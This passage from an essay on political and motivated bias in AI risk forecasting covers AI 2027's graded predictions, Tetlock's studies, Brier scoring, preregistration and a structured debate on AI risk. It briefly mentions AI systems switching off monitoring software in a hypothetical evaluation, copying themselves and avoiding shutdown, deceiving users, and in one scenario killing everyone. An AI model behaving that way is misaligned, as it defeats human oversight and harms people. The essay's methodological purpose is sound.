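The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects forecasts from more than 300 experts, as well as from superforecasters and members of the public. In its first results, published in November 2025, the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies and much more than the public. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave broadly similar answers. If career interests strongly shaped expectations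 of progress, people in such different jobs should have disagreed more, although they may have agreed because they had all read the same news. The superforecasters' answers were mostly close to the experts', and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress.

### What happened to the AI 2027 forecast

Not all forecasts from this community have been too cautious. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI systems surpass the best human programmers by March 2027, take over AI research and reach superintelligence within the year. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill everyone. The story included many predictions for specific dates, so Kokotajlo and his co-authors could later grade it.

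In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at roughly 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the apparent increase may be because they had stopped grading some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power.

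They also admitted specific mistakes. The story has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened. It has the leading American company secure against skilled criminal hackers, but they judged that the real companies were not. Their largest error concerned AI's prominence as a public issue, although they now doubt that the survey they chose measures this well. They had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research when the story began. But they considered their section on the automation of coding in early 2026 very accurate, and their estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind roughly right.

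Most of these errors were overestimates of how fast events would move, as the error test would predict of people inclined to alarm. But AI 2027 was never every author's central forecast. Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman programmer was 2030, so the title suggested more confidence in 2027 than some of the authors had.

Since *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues have moved their forecasts in both directions. They now forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using it for coding. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date was late 2029. Newspapers reported that he had pushed back his date for the possible destruction of humanity, but *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said their articles contained substantial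 errors. By April 2026 his median had moved earlier, to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), and in August the group's forecasts became slightly earlier again. A sound forecaster's revisions should not all go in a predictable direction, and so far the group's have not.

The August forecast shows how much depends on judgement. Its simplest version takes how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it, subtracts one, and assumes the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the result would double every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The result therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

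Anthropic's employees had reported a fourfold speed-up, which would bring the forecast date forward to autumn 2027. A METR study had found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, and starting from 1.04 puts the date in spring 2030. Kokotajlo thought the employees probably exaggerated, and METR thought its own figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. It was reasonable for him to choose a number between the two, whereas someone set on an early date would have used the employees' figure. He also lengthened the doubling time, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

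Kokotajlo used three methods of forecasting, based on programmers' speed, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete. He was encouraged that they "independently" gave nearly the same date, but he chose the estimates for all three himself, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing their numbers, but Lifland had seen one set of results before he finished.

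Outsiders have also found problems that the group had missed. In 2025 a critic examined the model behind *AI 2027* in detail. The group then agreed that a graph it had publicised did not closely represent the model's typical results, and withdrew one of its arguments that progress would accelerate. This was a mild failure of the scrutiny test, because the argument had passed the group's own checks until someone less sympathetic examined it, though the group did correct it publicly.

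Redwood Research, a safety organisation, did better on the scrutiny test. Anthropic had said it expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. That forecast makes safety research seem more urgent, so people in the field had a reason to welcome it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that the forecast would prove clearly wrong by the middle of 2027, and complained that Anthropic had not made clear how likely it thought the outcome was.

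Other forecasts for 2025 were also too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses forecasters who overshot, and notes that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Cotra's expectations for AI in 2026 were too low. Together with the tournament, these records show errors in both directions. Specialists expected too little progress between 2022 and 2025, and the most dramatic scenario predicted too much. All of these errors concern capability, not risk.

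The cue test is harder to apply to this community, which has no party leader. Its prominent members also usually change their forecasts when a new model appears, so their followers may be responding to the model rather than to them.

### Tetlock on ideology and accuracy

The largest study of whether politics makes experts' forecasts less accurate was about world affairs, not technology. Between 1984 and 2003 the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics professionally, and he reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). For a typical question, the experts estimated the probabilities that something such as a country's economic growth or a government's hold on power would rise, fall or stay about the same. They made more than 80,000 estimates, and Tetlock could then check whether events they had called 80%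 likely happened about 80% of the time.

The experts did only slightly better than someone who gave all three futures equal odds, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. Individual participants in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat such a formula.

Tetlock compared experts on the left with those on the right. He also compared "boomsters", who trusted human ingenuity to overcome shortages and environmental limits, with "doomsters", who expected those limits to bring disaster. This second comparison is the closest thing to a long test of optimists against pessimists. The two sides were about equally accurate in both comparisons, though left and right made different mistakes, each tending to expect what its theories implied.

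Style of thinking predicted accuracy better. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many small ones. He classified experts using a questionnaire about how they reasoned, for example whether they preferred simple explanations and disliked leaving questions open. Hedgehogs confidently applied one theory to everything. Foxes drew on several ideas, noticed when they conflicted, and gave less extreme probabilities. Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts about their own specialities, where they knew enough to explain away evidence against their theory. The experts journalists consulted most tended to be less accurate than the rest.

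Hedgehogs were also slower to change their minds after a mistake. One excuse Tetlock recorded from experts was that only the timing of their prediction was wrong. Kokotajlo made the same kind of argument in August 2026, when he said events were "roughly on track" for *AI 2027*, "just going a bit slower". This would be a poor defence if he could repeat it every year, but he and his colleagues publish dates and measure how far behind schedule events are, so readers can tell if the delay keeps growing.

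Tetlock's results give only qualified support to the calmer side in the dispute over AI. The superforecasters he and his colleagues identified in a later project mostly think like foxes, yet in 2022 they gave only a 2.3% chance to the olympiad result that came three years later. Caution and attention to past frequencies work well when the world changes slowly, as it did in most of Tetlock's questions, but less well when a technology improves faster than anything in the forecaster's experience. No forecaster has a track record on human extinction, and Tetlock's experts were forecasting events a few years away.

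The next large group of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

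## Methods researchers can use against their own bias

Knowing about bias or resolving to be fair gives people little protection against it. Kahan found signs that more reflective people can be more partisan. The methods below rely less on good intentions. Researchers either commit themselves before they know a result or show their reasoning to someone who expects a different result.

### Recorded forecasts and the Brier score

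People tend to remember having expected whatever happened. To prevent this, a group can write a question with a deadline, have each member record a probability privately, and score the answers when the deadline comes. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that debates about AI policy depend on unstated forecasts and people rarely state their starting beliefs.

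A question also needs a rule for deciding the answer. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Before they answer a question like this, forecasters need to know whether a proof counts as soon as a computer has checked it or only when the Clay Mathematics Institute awards the prize, which takes at least two years after publication.

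The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gave an event a 10% chance and it happened, the score is (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
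|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance, and says so, can expect an average score of 0.09 (10% of 0.81 plus 90% of 0.01), where lower is better. Saying zero would raise the expected score to 0.10, and saying 50% would raise it to 0.25.

The error test depends on the direction of a group's errors, which squaring hides, so the group should also compare its average forecast with how often the events happened. If its forecasts of AI milestones averaged 40%, but 60% of the milestones were reached on time, it underestimated AI progress by 20 percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament.

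Weather forecasters' track record suggests that regular scoring helps. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, attribute forecasters' remarkable accuracy in predicting rain partly to constant, unambiguous feedback. But the skill may not carry over to other subjects. In one study they describe, forecasters were more overconfident than university students about general knowledge.

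Forecasts of catastrophe get no such feedback. Asking the same people the same question again is a partial substitute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how the panel answered a question about AI's effect on society by 2040, then answered it again a year later, in 2026. If a group keeps revising its forecasts in the same direction, it is probably reacting too slowly to the evidence, and it can notice this long before 2040.

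A single probability can also hide how little the forecaster knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. CSET recommends reporting both numbers when ignorance matters more than randomness, as it does with AI risk. A range is more candid, but a wide enough one can never be wrong, so groups that use ranges should also record a single best estimate for scoring.

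### Imagining the opposite result

People judge a study partly by whether they like its conclusion. In *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, people who believed violent video games are harmful rated the quality of a study that found harmful effects at 4.71 on average, and one that found no effect at 3.21. Sceptics rated the same two studies at 3.36 and 4.15.

Researchers can ask, at each step of judging a study, whether they would have made the same judgement if the study had found the opposite. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tried this with people with firm views on the death penalty who were reading research on whether it deters murder. This method reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. A second experiment, on how people test their first impressions of someone's personality, had the same result. Axt and To describe other experiments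 in which similar prompts reduced overconfidence and hindsight bias.

Suppose a company tests its model with 200 prompts and finds that it almost never deceives users. An employee who is pleased with the result should ask whether she would have considered 200 prompts enough if the model had often deceived users. A safety researcher who calls the test too small should ask whether he would have cited it if the model had often deceived users.

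Trying to think of more alternatives can increase bias. In *When debiasing backfires*, some participants listed two ways an event could have turned out differently and others listed ten. Those asked for ten showed more hindsight bias, probably because the difficulty of the task suggested that there were few alternatives. Considering an alternative also does little if people find it implausible, so someone who thinks AI catastrophe is absurd may get nothing from the exercise. People also can't be sure how they would have reacted to a result they didn't get. A colleague can help with this by hiding a paper's results section until the reader has rated the method.

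### Preregistration and blind analysis

Researchers make many small choices after they see their data, such as which cases to exclude, and each choice can unknowingly favour the answer they want. In preregistration, they publish their hypothesis, sample size, scoring rules and analysis before collecting the data. In blind analysis, a method common in physics, a colleague hides which result is which until they finish the analysis.

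In a hypothetical test, a laboratory runs its new and old models 200 times each to see whether the new one switches off monitoring software more often. The new model clearly switches off the monitor in 10 runs and the old one in 6. In another 12 runs of the new model and 2 of the old one, the result is ambiguous because the model changes the monitor's settings but leaves it running.

| How the researchers count ambiguous runs | New model | Old model | Conclusion |
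|---|---|---|---|
| As harmless | 10 of 200 (5%) | 6 of 200 (3%) | The difference could easily be chance |
| As switching off the monitor | 22 of 200 (11%) | 8 of 200 (4%) | The new model is probably worse |

Both rules are defensible. A researcher worried about AI will be tempted to choose the stricter rule, and one who wants to release the model will be tempted to choose the looser one. Preregistration requires them to choose before the first run. To blind the grading, a colleague removes the models' names, shuffles the 400 transcripts and adds some invented ones with known answers to check the graders. The team reveals the names only after it has scored every transcript and fixed the analysis.

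Medical trials offer the best-known evidence that such commitments matter. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large trials of heart disease treatments funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, 2 of 25 found one. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because newer treatments had to improve on better existing care.

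Researchers in some recent AI studies have lost findings this way. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), on AI systems that review code, checked its scoring method against planted cases before measuring its main effect. Two of its four results at first looked significant, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.019 (the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect). None was significant after a correction for related cases, which count for less than independent ones. The paper notes that one reporting the uncorrected results "could have been written from this data".

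*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) describes a hostile review that researchers carried out on their own claims, using scoring rules they had fixed in advance. They were testing software that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning, and briefly believed they had shown that reversing a sentence's meaning changed the measurement less than rewording it did, in all 180 cases. In the review, they found that the comparison was unfair because the reversed sentences shared most of their words with the originals, while the reworded ones shared few. Most of their registered predictions about which claims were safest were also wrong, even though they had been watching for this kind of error.

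Preregistration does not fix a badly designed test, since a group that wants a reassuring answer can register one so easy that any model would pass. A preregistered plan also should not stop researchers from reporting surprises. If a model does something dangerous that the plan did not cover, the team should report it at once, label it as unplanned, and register a new test to see whether it happens again.

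### The ideological Turing test

In Alan Turing's test, a machine passes if judges cannot tell its written answers from a person's. The libertarian economist Bryan Caplan proposed a political version in 2011, after Paul Krugman had claimed that liberals understood conservatives' views better than the reverse. To pass Caplan's ideological Turing test, a person must explain an opponent's view so well that people who hold it believe the writer shares it.

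To run an ideological Turing test on AI risk, a group could ask five worried researchers and five sceptics why AI might or might not cause a catastrophe. Everyone answers twice, once sincerely and once as a member of the other side. Judges from each side then read the answers that claim to represent their side and try to pick out the impostors. The impostors pass if the judges do no better than guessing.

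The ideological Turing test is meant to expose caricatures of the other side, such as the belief that every sceptic is paid by the industry or that every worried researcher has seen too many films. A person can pass without agreeing with the other side, and passing shows only that they know its arguments, not that they have weighed them fairly. A good mimic might pass by copying the other side's vocabulary. Organisers must now also check that participants write the answers themselves, because a chatbot can imitate most political positions.

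### The structured debate on AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results of an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. This one tested whether people disagree about AI risk mainly because they caricature each other's views. If so, learning to state those views should bring them closer together.

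The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. All 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved the members of the concerned group.

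The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On the calls they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the participants then made forecasts on the most promising.

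The participants' estimates hardly moved. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to the reaction of governments and the public to AI, which had just grown much stronger after the release of GPT-4. Without a similar group that skipped the debate, nobody can tell how much of this small change came from the arguments.

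Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle. At the end, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists largely matched. Both sides knew, for example, that sceptics think killing everyone would be very hard, and that concerned people think nobody knows how to make powerful AI reliably safe. This was easier than a real ideological Turing test because no judges had to tell sincere answers from imitations. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

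The table gives the median answers on five possible cruxes. The last two columns show the estimated risk of catastrophe if the event happens by 2030 and if it does not.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, according to concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate, if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk estimate, if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
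| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The US government requires testing of AI before release | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

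The question about AI that can copy itself was one of the best at bringing the two sides together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The typical participant's estimate on either side would not have changed in response to faster economic growth before 2030, or to a partisan split in which one party's supporters were at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority.

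Among the questions that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would assume their peers had learned something important than that they would simply follow a cue. The difficulty of telling these two explanations apart also makes the cue test hard to interpret.

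Expectations about the more distant future explained more of the gap. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual tasks by 2100 (88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups' estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics.

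These dates reflected different priors about the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct. Neither prior is specific to a political party, and Bayes' rule does not determine which one to start from. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open whether motivated reasoning also played a part.

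The strict definition of catastrophe in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* explains little of the gap between its concerned and sceptical groups. The definition covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, and one reader objected that the focus on extinction could mislead, because AI might have terrible effects without killing everyone. But the groups also disagreed about whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, which the concerned group gave a 32% chance and the sceptics 1%.

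Scientists who have taken part in other adversarial collaborations report more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Those scientists could usually run an experiment together and see the result, while the people debating AI risk would have to wait until 2030 for theirs.

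### Politically mixed teams

When everyone on a team shares the same politics, they may all miss an assumption that an outsider would question. A mixed team is meant to catch such assumptions before publication. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025), psychologists with competing theories jointly designed two studies of 6,181 people to test whether conservatives are slower than liberals to change their minds in response to evidence. They found only very small differences. Readers on either side have more reason to trust that answer than one from a team whose members all expected the same result.

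Shi and colleagues (2019) found that mixed groups of editors tended to produce better Wikipedia articles than groups from one political side. But mixed groups may have been drawn to articles that were easier to improve, and Wikipedia has strict rules about sources that many research groups lack.

Recruiting such a team would be difficult in AI safety, where Berg and colleagues found hardly anyone on the right. Party may not be the most useful kind of difference either. On a study of dangerous capabilities, a left-wing researcher who doubts the danger is real may find more mistakes than a conservative who shares the team's fears. It is better to ask someone who doubts the result to check the data than to hire someone to speak for a party, since Little and Nunnari found that having to argue for a side distorts how people take in information.

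### Keeping party politics out of technical arguments

In his 2007 essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer", Eliezer Yudkowsky advised writers not to use current party politics to illustrate points about science or reasoning. He wrote that people treat political arguments like soldiers and feel that criticising an argument for their own side helps the enemy. His example was a logic puzzle from AI research about whether Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. He argued that the puzzle would work as well without mentioning Republicans, and that mentioning them might distract Republican readers or make them feel unwelcome.

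Researchers can easily avoid political examples when their subject doesn't require them. A paper about models that deceive their users, for instance, does not need a dishonest president as its example. Kahan and colleagues' table experiment indirectly supports this advice, since politics affected how people read figures about guns but not figures about skin cream. The advice has not been tested directly on technical writing about AI.

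Avoiding politics does more harm when the subject is policy. Whether AI causes a disaster depends partly on what governments do, which is why three participants in the debate lowered their estimates after governments began to respond. A safety researcher who leaves politics out of a forecast still has to make assumptions about whether Congress will act or companies will obey, and colleagues can't challenge those assumptions if they are unstated. If everyone in the group votes the same way, the assumptions may be the ones their party prefers.

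Yudkowsky did not tell people to ignore politics altogether. A group can keep party examples out of its technical argument and state its political assumptions separately, as forecasts. For example, a Republican and a Democrat can both use evidence to dispute the forecast "We give a 30% chance that Congress will require independent testing by 2028." The group can also check its policy advice by imagining the other party in charge of the agency it wants to create.

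### Whether language models can referee

A language model may seem a natural referee because it has no party membership or career to protect. Researchers can test whether a study's result affects the model's rating of its method by showing it the study in one session and the same study with the result reversed in another. Unlike a person, the model will not remember the first version.

Language models can imitate partisan reasoning. Dash and colleagues (2025) assigned models political identities and gave them gun-control figures like those in Kahan's experiment. Models were up to 90% more likely to read the figures correctly when the right answer suited their assigned identity, and instructions meant to remove the bias mostly failed. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models without a political identity generally did not endorse messages that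 used persuasion techniques, while models told to act as left-wing or right-wing users were divided over whether to endorse them.

Even without an assigned identity, a model can be a biased or inaccurate judge. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on political opinion using seven models with no assigned identities. The models' opinions did not shift as people's had, but their answers varied less than people's, and they inaccurately assessed how strong people would find an argument. Pate and colleagues also cite research showing that models tend to lean left and to prefer text they wrote themselves.

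The seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were small or old by the end of 2026, and newer ones may judge arguments better. A conflict of interest would remain, because a company's model would be judging evidence about whether that company's products are dangerous.

Models may be more useful as assistants. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that conversations with a model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories even when they thought they were talking to a human, which suggests that the evidence mattered more than who presented it. A model could likewise collect the best evidence against a group's conclusion, though it could argue just as fluently for a false claim. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI to help rival scientists who were working together on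 a disputed question. People on both sides could object to what it produced.

Anyone who uses an AI model as a referee should not tell it their politics or the answer they hope for. They should also turn off its memory of earlier conversations and compare its output with that of models from competing companies. They should treat the output as a reason to recheck the evidence, not as the final decision.

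### A procedure for a research group

A group testing a model for dangerous behaviour could combine these methods as follows:

1. Write down separately what the test could show about capability, about risk and about policy.
2. Have each member privately record a probability for the result, before any discussion.
3. Register the number of runs, the scoring rules, the treatment of ambiguous cases and the analysis. Ask someone who expects a different result to look for loopholes.
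4. Have a colleague hide the models' names and mix in cases with known answers. Finish the scoring and analysis before revealing the names.
5. Ask whether the group would accept the same test if it had found the opposite, and write down two reasons why the conclusion might be wrong.
6. Give the draft to a critic. Before replying, state the critic's objection in words the critic accepts.
7. Publish the result whichever way it comes out, together with the original forecasts and any changes to the plan. Once a year, calculate the group's Brier scores and check whether its errors lean towards more danger or less.
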